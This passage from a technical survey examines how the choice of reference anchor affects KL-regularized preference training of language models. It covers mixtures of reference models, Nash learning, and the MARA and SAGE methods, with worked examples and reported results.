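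Using an average of earlier models as the anchor slows the compounding. If averaging model weights had the same effect as averaging log-probabilities, three exact rounds with an equally weighted average that included the SFT model would tilt the policy by 1, 1.5 and 1.83 times r/β, instead of 1, 2 and 3 times. The learned average also raised the third-round win rate from 63.9% to 70.8% when no labels were reversed, so resistance to label noise cannot be its only benefit. With 70% of labels reversed, its win rate still fell to 46.4%.

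### A limit on how far the anchor can move

In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) applied TR-DPO's hard copies to an image-generating diffusion model, copying the policy into the anchor every 32 training steps. The model lost its ability to produce plausible images. They suggest that the anchor drifted so far from the pretrained model that staying close to the anchor no longer kept the policy's images realistic.

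Their solution is to set a limit, before training, on how far the anchor may move from the initial model. During training, they compare how accurately the anchor and the initial model predict the noise in a small sample of preferred images. When the difference exceeds the limit, they freeze the anchor and continue training the policy against it. At the exact optimum, freezing the anchor after j copies would stop the compounding at a total tilt of (j + 1)·r/β.

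The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and five automatic scorers to compare each trained model's images with the original model's. The table shows each trained model's win rate, averaged across the scorers.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO with a fixed anchor | 69.4% |
| Learning rate increased fivefold | 24.4% |
| β reduced to a fifth | 69.5% |
| Anchor reset to the initial model at the limit | 69.6% |
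| Anchor frozen at the limit | 76.8% |

Combining the frozen anchor with changes to how training treats different denoising steps raised the win rate to 78.8%. Performance fell sharply with more frequent copying when there was no limit, but with the limit the model did better than ordinary DPO whether copies came every 32, 64 or 128 steps.

Resetting the anchor to the initial model gave almost no gain, probably because each reset also restored the original constraint. Lowering β had only a small effect, which is harder to explain with the formula for exact rounds and again suggests that the path of training matters. However, Kang and colleagues tried only one smaller value of β in this comparison.

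The same principle could apply to language models, with a different limit. A developer could freeze the anchor once its KL from the SFT model, measured on a fixed set of prompts, reached a chosen value. An anchor that mixes the current policy with a fixed model, as in Nash-MD, also keeps pulling the policy towards the original model.

### Effects on diversity

Only two of these studies provide evidence about diversity in language models, and neither establishes whether a moving anchor preserves it. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured Self-BLEU, which rises as a model's replies share more wording. At equal Self-BLEU, TR-DPO's replies had higher quality ratings than DPO's. This is a better trade-off between quality and variety, but it does not mean moving the anchor makes replies more varied at a given β. Self-BLEU, like distinct n-grams, reflects wording rather than meaning.

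Zhang and Ba found that pass@16 on math problems improved along with single-sample accuracy. They conclude that an averaged anchor can reduce the drop in pass@k common in reasoning RL. But higher accuracy alone could explain the rise in pass@16. They also measured token entropy, but to compare forward and reverse KL penalties, not fixed and moving anchors.

The other comparisons measured win rates, accuracy, rewards or calibration. None of the studies tracked the shares of different correct solutions before and after an anchor update. That measurement would show whether the update locks in an accidental loss of diversity, as expected from the 34:1 example.

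## Can several distributions be mixed into one anchor?

Penalizing the policy's drift from several models at once has the same effect as penalizing its drift from one mixture of them. With the usual reverse-KL penalty, this mixture is geometric, so it favors replies that are fairly likely under all the models. A mixture can also combine a moving anchor with the original one, which limits how far the policy can eventually drift.

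### Two ways to average models

Suppose a developer penalizes drift from K models, π₁ to π_K, and gives each a share αᵢ of the penalty, with the shares adding up to 1. The total reverse-KL penalty is

Σᵢ αᵢ · KL(π‖πᵢ) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / (π₁(y)^α₁ · … · π_K(y)^α_K)]

Dividing the product in the denominator by its sum over all replies, F, gives a probability distribution called the geometric mixture, π_geo. The penalty becomes

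Σᵢ αᵢ · KL(π‖πᵢ) = KL(π‖π_geo) − log F

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so the optimum is the ordinary tilted distribution with the geometric mixture as the anchor. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves this. In the DPO loss, the mixture's log-ratio between two replies is the weighted average of the reference models' log-ratios.

With the forward KL, averaging over the replies of several models is the same as averaging over their arithmetic mixture, π_avg = Σ αᵢ · πᵢ, so

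Σᵢ αᵢ · KL(πᵢ‖π) = KL(π_avg‖π) + constant

A developer can also use the arithmetic mixture as the anchor for a reverse-KL penalty, but the result is not equivalent to a sum of separate penalties.

The table mixes the running anchor equally with a second model that favors C instead of A.

| Reply | Running anchor | Second model | Geometric mixture | Arithmetic mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.249 | 0.325 |
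| B (good) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.359 | 0.250 |
| C (good) | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.249 | 0.325 |
| D (bad) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.144 | 0.100 |

Both mixtures make A and C equally likely, so the optimal policy would no longer favor A by 12 to 1. The geometric mixture also shifts probability towards B and D because the models agree about them, which makes D, the bad reply, more likely than it was under either model. With an ordinary reverse-KL penalty at β = 0.5, the optimal policy would give D 2.2% of the time with the geometric mixture and 1.5% with the arithmetic one.

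Now suppose the second model almost never gives C. Its probabilities are 0.05 for A, 0.85 for B, one in 100 million for C and 0.10 for D. C then has a probability of about 0.003% under the geometric mixture and 2.5% under the arithmetic one. In a geometric mixture, a reply becomes rare if either model gives it a low enough probability. Reducing the second model's share to 10% weakens this effect and raises C to 1.2%. If the second model's probability for C were exactly zero, any nonzero share for that model would remove C from the geometric mixture.

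In a geometric mixture, one model can veto a reply by giving it a very low probability, which is useful when the reply is bad. If only one model were likely to make mistake D, the geometric mixture would nearly eliminate it, while an equal arithmetic mixture would keep half of its probability. The developer therefore has to weigh filtering out one model's errors against keeping good replies that only one model is likely to produce.

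A geometric mixture gives zero probability to any reply that has zero probability under one of its models, so it can be narrower than every one of them. Suppose one model splits its replies evenly between A and B, and another splits them evenly between B and C. Their geometric mixture always gives B, while their equal-weight arithmetic mixture gives B half the time and A and C a quarter of the time each. An arithmetic mixture's entropy is never lower than the average entropy of its models, but a geometric mixture's can be.

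*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* also bounds how far a policy trained on n preference pairs can fall short of the best one. When the shortfall is measured on the KL-penalized objective, the bound shrinks as 1/n with reverse KL and as 1/√n with forward KL. When it is measured on reward alone, both bounds shrink as 1/√n, although the forward-KL result requires the penalty to weaken as n grows.

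These bounds are of little use for estimating how much data a real run needs. The reverse-KL bound contains the factor e^(4R), where R is the largest possible reward. At R = 5, this factor is about 485 million. The 1/n rate matches an earlier result for a single anchor, so the theory does not show that mixing anchors makes learning more efficient.

### Training with several reference models

Le, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, adapted DPO to several reference models before the exact solution was known. Their method, MRPO, maximizes a lower bound on the objective. The optimum of this bound replaces the anchor with a weighted harmonic mean:

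π̃(y) = 1 / (α₁/π₁(y) + … + α_K/π_K(y))

For the two models in the table above, the renormalized harmonic mean gives A and C 17.3% each, B 46.8% and D 18.7%. It penalizes disagreement more heavily than the geometric mixture does.

The choice of average matters far more for whole replies, whose probabilities can differ widely between models. Suppose one model gives a reply a log-probability of −200 and another gives it −300. With equal shares and before renormalizing, the log-probability is −200.7 under the arithmetic mixture, −250 under the geometric mixture and −299.3 under the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean depends almost entirely on the model that gives the reply the lower probability. Le and colleagues report log-probability gaps of hundreds of units between models from different families.

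To keep training stable, the method clips the other models' log-probabilities to a narrow band around those of the model being trained. If that model starts with a log-probability of −200 and the band is 5%, another model's value of −300 becomes −210. The band is wider for the reply in each pair to which the reference models assign the lower probability.

MRPO also sets each model's share separately for every pair, in proportion to the size of its log-ratio between the two replies. If one model favors the chosen reply by 5 and another favors the rejected reply by 15, their shares are 25% and 75%, so a more confident model gets more weight even when it is wrong. Because the shares and the clipping change from pair to pair, the loss doesn't correspond to any single anchor, and the formula for the optimum holds only approximately.

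The experiments used chat versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen1.5 with about 7 billion parameters. When Llama was the policy and Mistral the additional reference, MRPO ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO on all six datasets, by 2.6 to 6.5 points. With the roles reversed, the gain was only 0.2 to 3.8 points, probably because Mistral was already the stronger model. However, the ranking used the policy's probabilities divided by the mixed anchor's, so the additional model contributed directly to the score.

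Tests of the policy's own replies are more informative. GPT-4o compared MRPO and DPO on 300 prompts each from HH-RLHF and AlpacaEval. MRPO won 45.0% and lost 31.3% on HH-RLHF, and won 24.0% and lost 15.3% on AlpacaEval. With three reference models, MRPO's average score on six standard benchmarks was 1.0 to 1.3 points higher than DPO's. The largest gain was on GSM8K, where Mistral's score rose from 53.7 to 60.5.

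Clipping was essential. The table shows percent accuracy on held-out pairs for a Llama policy on the hardest of the small datasets. The additional reference was either Mistral or another version of Llama, fine-tuned on different data.

| Maximum width of the band | Llama added | Mistral added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 54 | 54 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 56 | 61 |
| 1 | 53 | 49 |
| No clipping | 51 | 45 |

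Mistral helped most, but only when clipping limited it to small adjustments of the original anchor. Without clipping, the policy did worse than one trained with ordinary DPO. Liu, Liu and Cohan similarly found that a strong model from another family could be a poor anchor. Le and colleagues measured accuracy and win rates, so their results don't show whether a mixed anchor makes a policy's replies more varied.

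### Why similar models add little

Wang and colleagues extend their tempered anchor to several models by raising each model's probabilities to its own exponent and multiplying the results. This is called a logarithmic opinion pool. A geometric mixture is a pool whose exponents are positive and add up to 1. More generally, the exponents can add up to more than 1, which sharpens the pool. An exponent can also be negative, so that a reply becomes less likely in the pool when that model gives it a higher probability.

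A simple calculation shows when pooling helps. Every question has two possible answers, and each model gives the right answer some log-odds, which vary from question to question. Wang and colleagues assume that these log-odds follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ, and that the correlation between any two models is ρ. If m equally good models are pooled and the pool's more likely answer is always used, the accuracy is

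Φ(√(m / (σ² · (1 + ρ(m − 1)))))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With σ = 1, the formula gives these accuracies:

| Correlation between models | One model | Four models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 90% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 84% | 85% | 85% |

Highly correlated models tend to be wrong on the same questions, so adding more of them cannot correct the errors. Checkpoints from one training run, or models that imitated the same teacher, are probably this correlated. The MRPO results fit this explanation, since adding another Llama raised accuracy by 2 points, while adding Mistral raised it by 7.

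Wang and colleagues tested pooling on GSM8K with four small models. One model generated up to 200 candidate solutions per problem, and all four scored each candidate by its average log-probability per token. The researchers chose the exponents using 200 problems and tested the pool on 1,119 others. The table gives average accuracy in percent. "Best simple selection" means picking the candidate that scores highest with one model or with the plain sum of all four scores, whichever worked best.

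| Model that wrote the candidates | Sampled answers | Best simple selection | Highest pool score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

The pool improved greatly on the three weaker models' sampled answers, but most of that gain was possible without tuning a pool. When Gemma wrote the candidates, the best exponent was 33.9 for Phi, 10.2 for Qwen3 and close to zero for Gemma, so the pool mostly ranked Gemma's solutions by Phi's probabilities. None of these pools matched Phi's own sampled answers. The gain of about 3 points when Phi wrote the candidates is more relevant to a developer who already has one much stronger model, but simple selection achieved that too.

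Estimating correlations is also difficult. Exponents calculated directly from the estimated means and correlations worked well with Qwen3's candidates, at 76.2%, but gave no improvement with Gemma's, at 43.4%.

### Mixing the original anchor back in

When a developer repeatedly copies the policy into the anchor, the effect of the reward compounds every round. Mixing the original anchor, π₀, back in each time limits this. Let λ be the original anchor's share of a geometric mixture with the current policy, and let η now stand for the step size, which is 1 divided by the KL weight used in each round. With a fixed reward, the exact optimum of the next round is

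π_next ∝ π_now^(1−λ) · π₀^λ · exp(η·r)

The process reaches a fixed point when the next policy equals the current one. Writing π for both and taking logs gives

log π = (1 − λ) log π + λ log π₀ + η·r + constant

λ log π = λ log π₀ + η·r + constant

π ∝ π₀ · exp(r / (λ/η))

The fixed point is the ordinary tilted distribution with an effective β of λ/η. If training starts at π₀, the factor multiplying the reward after t rounds is (η/λ) · (1 − (1 − λ)^t). With η = 2 and λ = 0.25, the factor is 2, 3.5 and 4.6 after the first three rounds and approaches 8, which corresponds to an effective β of 0.125. Without mixing, it would rise by 2 every round without limit.

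Mixing in the original anchor protects the policy from reward model mistakes only if that anchor's share, λ, is large enough for the chosen step size. In the earlier example, the reward model scores a garbled reply too highly, and with an unmixed moving anchor the reply's probability reaches 91% by the eighth round. With λ = 0.25, the probability never exceeds 0.33%. With λ = 0.1, the effective β is only 0.05, and the probability eventually reaches 99.8%.

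Mixing also repairs accidental losses of diversity, which copying the policy into the anchor would preserve. Suppose the ratio of A to C has drifted from the original anchor's 12:1 to 34:1. Mixing with λ = 0.25 shrinks the gap between the current and original log-ratios by a quarter each round. With exact updates, the ratio falls to about 26:1 after one round, 15:1 after five and 12.7:1 after ten. Mixing restores the original anchor's proportions, including any concentration it already had.

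### When preferences form a game

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of mixture for preferences that no single reward can represent. For example, a group of people may prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, even if each person has a consistent ranking. The method therefore trains a preference model, which takes two replies and estimates how likely a person is to prefer one to the other.

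Training becomes a game between two policies, each trying to give the preferred reply while paying a KL penalty of weight τ for drifting from the anchor. The goal is the Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can do better by changing on its own. Both policies are the same at this equilibrium, π*, which satisfies

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(P(y beats π*)/τ)

where P(y beats π*) is the chance that people prefer y to a reply drawn from π*. This looks like a tilted distribution, but the reward is now a win rate that changes with the policy.

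This difference can remove concentration that the policy would otherwise inherit from the anchor. Suppose the anchor produces replies A, B and C in the ratio 12:5:1, and that B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each two-thirds of the time. If the three replies had equal fixed rewards, the policy would keep the 12:5:1 ratio at any β. In the game at τ = 0.01, the equilibrium policy produces A 30.5% of the time, B 38.3% and C 31.1%. When A becomes too common, B wins more often and gains probability. C gains in the same way when B is too common, and A gains when C is too common.

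Munos and colleagues give a similar example with three nearly equal-sized groups of raters. The equilibrium spreads its probability almost evenly over three replies, while a policy that maximizes a fitted reward always gives the same one. But their reward-maximizing policy has no KL penalty, and adding one could also keep its replies varied.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) shows that the game and the fixed reward can also lead to the same policy when the payoff for a pair of replies is the sum of a separate score for each reply. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of winning have exactly this form. The win probability, which Nash learning normally uses, has it only approximately, when the differences in reward are small. If preferences contain only weak cycles, the first round of an iterative method gives almost the same policy as an ordinary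 reward, and the second round captures most of the correction for the cycles.

Munos and colleagues use an algorithm called Nash-MD to find the equilibrium. Each round applies the update from the previous subsection with λ = ητ, but replaces the reward with the probability that a reply is preferred to one drawn from the mixture. They prove that after T rounds the forward KL from the equilibrium to the policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), provided the step size shrinks over time. At τ = 0.1, this bound guarantees a KL below 0.1 nats after about 8,000 rounds of exact updates.

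Sampling replies from a geometric mixture is hard in practice because, as with tempering, it requires comparing whole sequences. Munos and colleagues therefore average the two models' logits at every token, which gives a somewhat different distribution. An arithmetic mixture would be easy to sample, because one could pick a model at random for each reply and let it write the whole thing.

In their summarization experiment, Munos and colleagues used the mixture only to generate the opponent's replies, and the KL penalty still measured drift from the SFT model. The best opponent gave the SFT model a 12.5% share. With PaLM 2, a larger model, as the judge, the resulting policy's summaries beat those of a standard RLHF policy in 59.8% of comparisons. The figure was 48.9% when the policy trained against itself and 14.8% when it trained only against the SFT model. These results support using a mixed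 opponent, but the experiment didn't test a mixed anchor. Munos and colleagues also caution that the RLHF policy relied on a different kind of preference signal and that they didn't tune each method separately.

Later methods avoid sampling from the mixture. INPO, introduced in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), draws both replies from the current policy. It uses the mixture only in a squared loss on log-probabilities, which are easy to compute for given replies. Starting from a Llama 3 8B SFT model, INPO reached a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 42.6%. This compares well with other online methods but doesn't isolate the effect of the mixture.

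*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating it. Its method, Nash Prox, penalizes drift from both a fixed reference model and a running average of the policy's weights. Like any sum of reverse-KL penalties, these two are equivalent to one penalty whose anchor is a geometric mixture of the two models. If the penalty coefficient for the running average is ten times the one for the fixed model, the fixed model's share of the mixture is 1/11.

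In an experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, a separate judge preferred Nash Prox to Online IPO in 56.3% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. Tiapkin and colleagues describe the additional penalty as the main difference between the two implementations. Once the policy stops changing, the running average converges to it and the penalty disappears, so the final target is the same with or without the penalty. The gain therefore probably comes from more stable training. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD out of the comparison because sampling from its mixtures was too slow, and they estimated that it would take about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

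### Imitating another β without retraining

A geometric mixture of an anchor and the policy trained from it can imitate a different KL weight. If the policy is the exact tilted distribution for β, then giving the policy a weight of λ and the anchor a weight of 1 − λ yields

π_ref^(1−λ) · π_tilt^λ ∝ π_ref · exp(λ·r/β)

This is the optimum for a KL weight of β/λ. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses this identity to adjust the strength of preference training while the model generates text. Values of λ between 0 and 1 move the output back towards the anchor, and values above 1 extrapolate beyond the trained policy. In the running example, a policy trained at β = 0.5 gives the bad reply D 1.5% of the time. Mixing with λ = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1 and raises this to 3.9%, while λ = 2 corresponds to β = 0.25 and lowers it to 0.2%.

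The method combines the two models' logits at every token, so it only approximates a mixture of whole replies. It also assumes that training reached its optimum. If the ratio of A to C has drifted to 34:1, mixing with λ = 0.5 brings it back to about 20:1. Extrapolating with λ = 2 increases the ratio to about 96:1, because extrapolation exaggerates every difference between the policy and the anchor, including accidental ones.

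Running both models doubles decoding time and memory, so the method is most useful for finding a good β before a final training run. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains a single model to match the mixture's token probabilities, so only that model has to run at decoding time. The procedure can be repeated, mixing the original anchor with the newly trained model each time. In the exact case, two rounds at λ = 1.5 would multiply the original tilt by 2.25. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) instead aims to build the adjustment into one model without retraining it for each setting.

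## Is changing the anchor different from changing the reward or the divergence?

With a reverse-KL penalty, changing the anchor is mathematically the same as adding a bonus to the reward, although training software often handles the two differently. Changing the divergence instead affects how strongly the reward reshapes the policy and the path training takes. At the exact optimum, however, the usual alternatives to reverse KL still give replies with equal reward the same relative probabilities they had under the anchor.

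### One objective written two ways

Suppose a developer replaces the anchor π_ref with another distribution, q, that gives nonzero probability to the same replies. The log-ratio inside the KL penalty splits into two parts:

log(π/q) = log(π/π_ref) − log(q/π_ref)

Putting this into the objective gives

E[r] − β · KL(π‖q) = E[r + β log(q/π_ref)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

The left side uses the new anchor q with the original reward, while the right side keeps the original anchor π_ref and adds a bonus of β log(q/π_ref) to the reward. The two sides are equal for every policy, so they have the same optimum, proportional to q · exp(r/β). Multiplying q by a constant adds the same amount to every reply's reward, so q doesn't have to sum to 1. For a tempered anchor, the bonus is β(κ − 1) log π_ref.

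In the running example, the anchor makes the good reply A 12 times as likely as the good reply C. At β = 0.5, adding a bonus of 0.5 × log 12, or 1.24, to C's reward makes the two equally likely. The right bonus depends on β. If the developer later lowers β to 0.25 and leaves the bonus at 1.24, the bonus multiplies C's odds relative to A by 144, and C becomes 12 times as likely as A. If the developer had instead edited the anchor to make A and C equally likely, they would still be equally likely at the new β.

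### Where the two versions part in training

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The KL penalty usually isn't rescaled this way. Suppose β is 0.001 and a group contains four copies of A and four of C, all correct. With an edited anchor, the rewards are equal and only the weak KL penalty acts. With a bonus, C's reward is higher by 0.0025. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.0012 gives scores of about +1 for C and −1 for A, which makes the bonus roughly 800 times stronger than intended. The unscaled KL penalty is then too weak to keep A's probability from falling to near zero.

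Neither version helps with a reply that the policy never samples. If a good reply has a one-in-a-million probability, 512 samples have a 0.05% chance of including it, no matter how large its bonus is. But if q is a model the developer can run, the developer can add q's replies to the training data.

Errors in the reward can also outweigh an improvement to the anchor. At β = 0.001, a reward error of 0.01 shifts the log-odds of two replies by 10, whereas removing A's 12-to-1 lead shifts them by only 2.5. So with a learned reward and a weak penalty, a better anchor may make little difference unless the developer also evens out the rewards of good replies.

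### The identity in DPO

DPO has no explicit reward to which a developer could add a bonus. As before, Δθ and Δref are the chosen reply's log-probability margins under the policy and the old anchor. Let Δq be its margin under the new one. Replacing the anchor gives

Loss = −log σ( β(Δθ − Δref) − m ), where m = β(Δq − Δref)

The new anchor acts as a target margin, m, that the chosen reply must reach. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes SimPO and a related method, ODPO, in this form, subtracting a margin from the difference in rewards. In the example, an anchor that makes A and C equally likely sets the margin at +1.24 when raters chose C over A and at −1.24 when they chose A over C. No change of anchor can make the margin positive in both cases.

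DPO's implicit reward also has to be calculated with the anchor used in training. If raters are indifferent between A and C, a policy trained with the new anchor gives A and C equal probability. Calculating the rewards with the old anchor would wrongly make C's reward 1.24 higher than A's.

*AlphaDPO* (2024) builds a different anchor as training proceeds. It treats SimPO as DPO with a uniform anchor and a constant margin, and argues that the SFT model may not distinguish the chosen reply from the rejected one. Its method, α-DPO, uses an adaptive anchor:

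π_adaptive(y) ∝ U(y) · (π(y)/π_ref(y))^α

U is the uniform distribution, and α = 0 gives a uniform anchor. A larger α raises the anchor's probability for replies that the policy already gives more often than the reference model does. Each update treats the anchor as fixed. Leaving out normalization, and writing γ for SimPO's constant margin, each pair's weight is

σ( γ − β(1 − α)Δθ − αβΔref )

Ordinary DPO gives more weight to pairs that the reference model ranks correctly. Here Δref has the opposite sign, so pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly get more weight. With β = 1, α = 0.1, γ = 0 and Δθ = 0, a pair with Δref = −3 has a weight of 0.57, compared with 0.05 in DPO.

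The adaptive anchor therefore pushes slightly away from the reference model. With γ = 0, this simplified version settles at

π ∝ π_ref^(−α/(1−α)) · exp(r/(β(1 − α)))

At α = 0.1 the exponent on the reference model is −0.11. If raters were indifferent between A and C, C would be about 1.3 times as likely as A, even though A is 12 times as likely as C under the reference model. This anchor, like a uniform one, does not discourage gibberish.

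### MARA: equal probability for every good reply

GX-Chen and colleagues use the identity to choose the optimum they want. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes only the rewards within each batch:

1. Draw replies from the current policy and score them.
2. Count a reply as good if its reward is at least a threshold τ. With a known reward scale, τ can be a constant. For learned rewards, GX-Chen and colleagues use an upper percentile of the batch's scores.
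3. Find z, the good reply with the highest probability under the anchor.
4. Replace each good reply's reward with r(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)).
5. Leave all other rewards unchanged, and train with the usual KL penalty.

The bonus in step 4 is zero for z and grows as a good reply becomes less likely under the anchor. In the tilted distribution, it cancels the reply's own anchor probability:

π_ref(y) · exp(r_new(y)/β) = π_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β)

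The right side is the same for every good reply, so they all become equally likely. In the running example, with β = 0.5 and τ = 1, z is A.

| Reply | Anchor | Original reward | MARA reward | Ordinary optimum | MARA optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 0.60 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.657 | 0.331 |
| B (good) | 0.25 | 1 | 1.44 | 0.274 | 0.331 |
| C (good) | 0.05 | 1 | 2.24 | 0.055 | 0.331 |
| D (bad) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.015 | 0.007 |

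Flattening the whole anchor would make D more likely. MARA in effect flattens the anchor completely, but only among the good replies, so D becomes less likely.

Another version edits both the reward and the anchor. It gives every good reply the reward r(z) and replaces the reply's own anchor probability with π_ref(z). With a reverse-KL penalty, both versions multiply a good reply's gradient by r(z) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(z)), so they produce the same updates.

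MARA also removes reward differences above the threshold. This protects diversity from small errors in a reward model, but an excellent reply gets no extra reward for being better than one that barely qualifies. A wrong answer that a checker accepts can do real damage, because the bonus is largest for replies that are unlikely under the anchor. MARA equalizes probability across individual texts rather than ideas. If one solution has 1,000 acceptable wordings and another has 10, the exact optimum gives the first solution 100 times as much probability.

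### What MARA achieved

When the task was to output 1 or 2 at random, ordinary training nearly always collapsed to one answer, but many MARA runs learned the required format and still produced the two numbers about equally often.

GX-Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a learned reward. They tested it on other prompts and scored the replies for quality with a second reward model. The last column is the average number of functionally different replies to a prompt.

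| Method | Test reward | Semantic diversity | Different replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA was added to the RLOO algorithm. With reverse KL, it increased the number of different replies by about one standard error, and semantic diversity fell slightly. The forward-KL version did better on both test reward and the number of different replies. The clearest benefit here was higher quality on new prompts rather than more variety.

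They also applied MARA to a model that writes molecules as text, with rewards for binding strongly to a target and being practical to synthesize. Across two tasks and two quality thresholds, with five runs per setting, MARA found on average 4% to 12% more unique high-reward molecules than REINVENT, an established RL method for drug discovery. It also needed fewer reward evaluations to find high-reward molecules. Two measures of broader structural variety stayed about the same, which fits MARA's design, since it treats every distinct molecule alike, however similar it is to the others.

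### SAGE: guiding the policy through the anchor

MARA uses the reward to select which replies get a bonus. In *SAGE*, Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) try to guide exploration without knowing which replies are correct. They multiply the anchor by a positive guide function, g, and penalize drift from g · π_ref. This gives each reply a bonus of β log g, by the anchor–reward identity. The guide is a product of one factor per token, and the paper tests three kinds.

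The random guide draws most factors from a bell curve centered on 1. The token guide tends to give larger factors to tokens that the policy considers unlikely. The branch guide uses the entropy H of the policy's next-token distribution:

g = 1 + γ · max(0, H − τ)

The main experiments set γ to 0.3 and τ to 1.2, so a position with an entropy of 2.2 nats gets a factor of 1.3, and a more predictable position with an entropy below 1.2 nats gets a factor of 1. The idea is that high entropy often marks a point where the reasoning could take several routes.

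Lee and colleagues prove that a large enough guide value can lift a rare correct solution above any chosen probability threshold. Their illustration compares a common solution with a rare one that has a probability of one in a million. They assign the first step an entropy of 0.1 on the common path and 5.0 on the rare path, which gives the rare solution a factor of 121. But both solutions start from the same prompt, so their first-step entropy must be the same. The branch guide can only favor replies that reach more uncertain positions later, so it cannot favor one next token over another where two solutions diverge. The illustration also sets γ to 30, a hundred times the value in the main experiments.

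In their implementation, Lee and colleagues estimate the penalty at each token as ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the shaped anchor's probability divided by the policy's. If training differentiates this estimate directly, as GRPO implementations commonly do, the average gradient at a given position is g times the gradient of the forward KL from the original anchor, because the branch factor g is the same for every possible token at that position. The guide would then strengthen the pull towards the original anchor at uncertain positions. That could preserve several routes, but for a different reason from the one in the theory.

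The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B after light supervised fine-tuning. The table gives averages over three sets of math problems and five seeds, in percent.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 22.7 | 70.8 |
| GRPO, reverse KL | 26.6 | 71.4 |
| GRPO, no KL | 25.8 | 70.1 |
| GRPO, forward KL | 26.5 | 72.7 |
| Random guide | 26.7 | 72.2 |
| Token guide | 25.2 | 71.8 |
| Branch guide | 28.4 | 72.9 |

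The branch guide did best on both averages, but the margins are small. Much of its lead on pass@1 came from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where the guide scored 46.5% and GRPO 43.0%. Scores on that set varied by about 6 points between seeds. Lee and colleagues also used AMC23 to compare settings for γ and τ, so the result on that set is not a fully independent test.

With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model already trained for long reasoning, the branch guide improved on GRPO by only 0.3 points on both pass@1 and pass@64. It had a larger effect with BNPO, another RL algorithm, raising pass@1 from 24.3% to 27.1% and pass@256 from 69.9% to 71.5%. The BNPO baseline had no KL penalty, so the improvement could come from adding a penalty, from the guide, or from both.

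Some evidence suggests that the guided model reasons differently. Keyword searches of correct solutions to AIME problems found proof by contradiction in 3.3% with the branch guide and 0.8% with ordinary GRPO. The guided model also did better on logic puzzles unlike the training problems, at every number of attempts allowed.

Lee and colleagues argue against dropping the KL penalty because, without it, training reward rose while test scores fell. The unpenalized policy also had smaller gradients throughout training, which they interpret as early collapse. But removing a term from the loss could itself make gradients smaller, and the 0.8-point difference in average pass@1 is within the variation between seeds.

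Their objection to forward KL is that it leaves too much probability on wrong answers. The exact optimum supports this. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts before training and β is 0.05, as in their experiments, the optimal model would answer wrongly about two times in a million with a reverse-KL penalty and about 5% of the time with a forward-KL penalty. But the trained models were right on only about a quarter of first attempts, so they were far from either optimum, and the two penalties gave almost the same pass@1.

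### Does a forward-KL penalty spread the policy?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the common distinction between mode-seeking reverse KL and mass-covering forward KL describes matching a fixed target, and that a forward-KL penalty in RL does something else. Under that distinction, a policy trained with reverse KL settles on a few peaks of its target, while one trained with forward KL has to cover all of them. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gave this as a reason to extend DPO to other divergences.

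Their objection follows from the objective. With a forward-KL penalty, and leaving out terms that don't depend on the policy, training maximizes

Σ π(y) · r(y) + β Σ π_ref(y) · log π(y)

Its derivative with respect to π(y) is r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y). Forward-KL matching to a fixed target h would instead maximize Σ h(y) log π(y), whose derivative is h(y)/π(y). The probabilities must sum to 1, so the two lead to the same updates if their derivatives differ only by a constant, c. This requires

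h(y) = β π_ref(y) + (r(y) + c) · π(y)

Unless all rewards are equal, h depends on the current policy, so there is no fixed target to cover. At the optimum, the derivative equals the same number, Λ, for every reply. Assuming that at least one of the best replies has some probability under the anchor, this gives

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. Two replies with equal rewards have the same denominator, so they keep the anchor's ratio. In the running example at β = 0.5, the forward-KL optimum gives A 64.4%, B 26.8%, C 5.4% and D 3.4%. A is still 12 times as likely as C.

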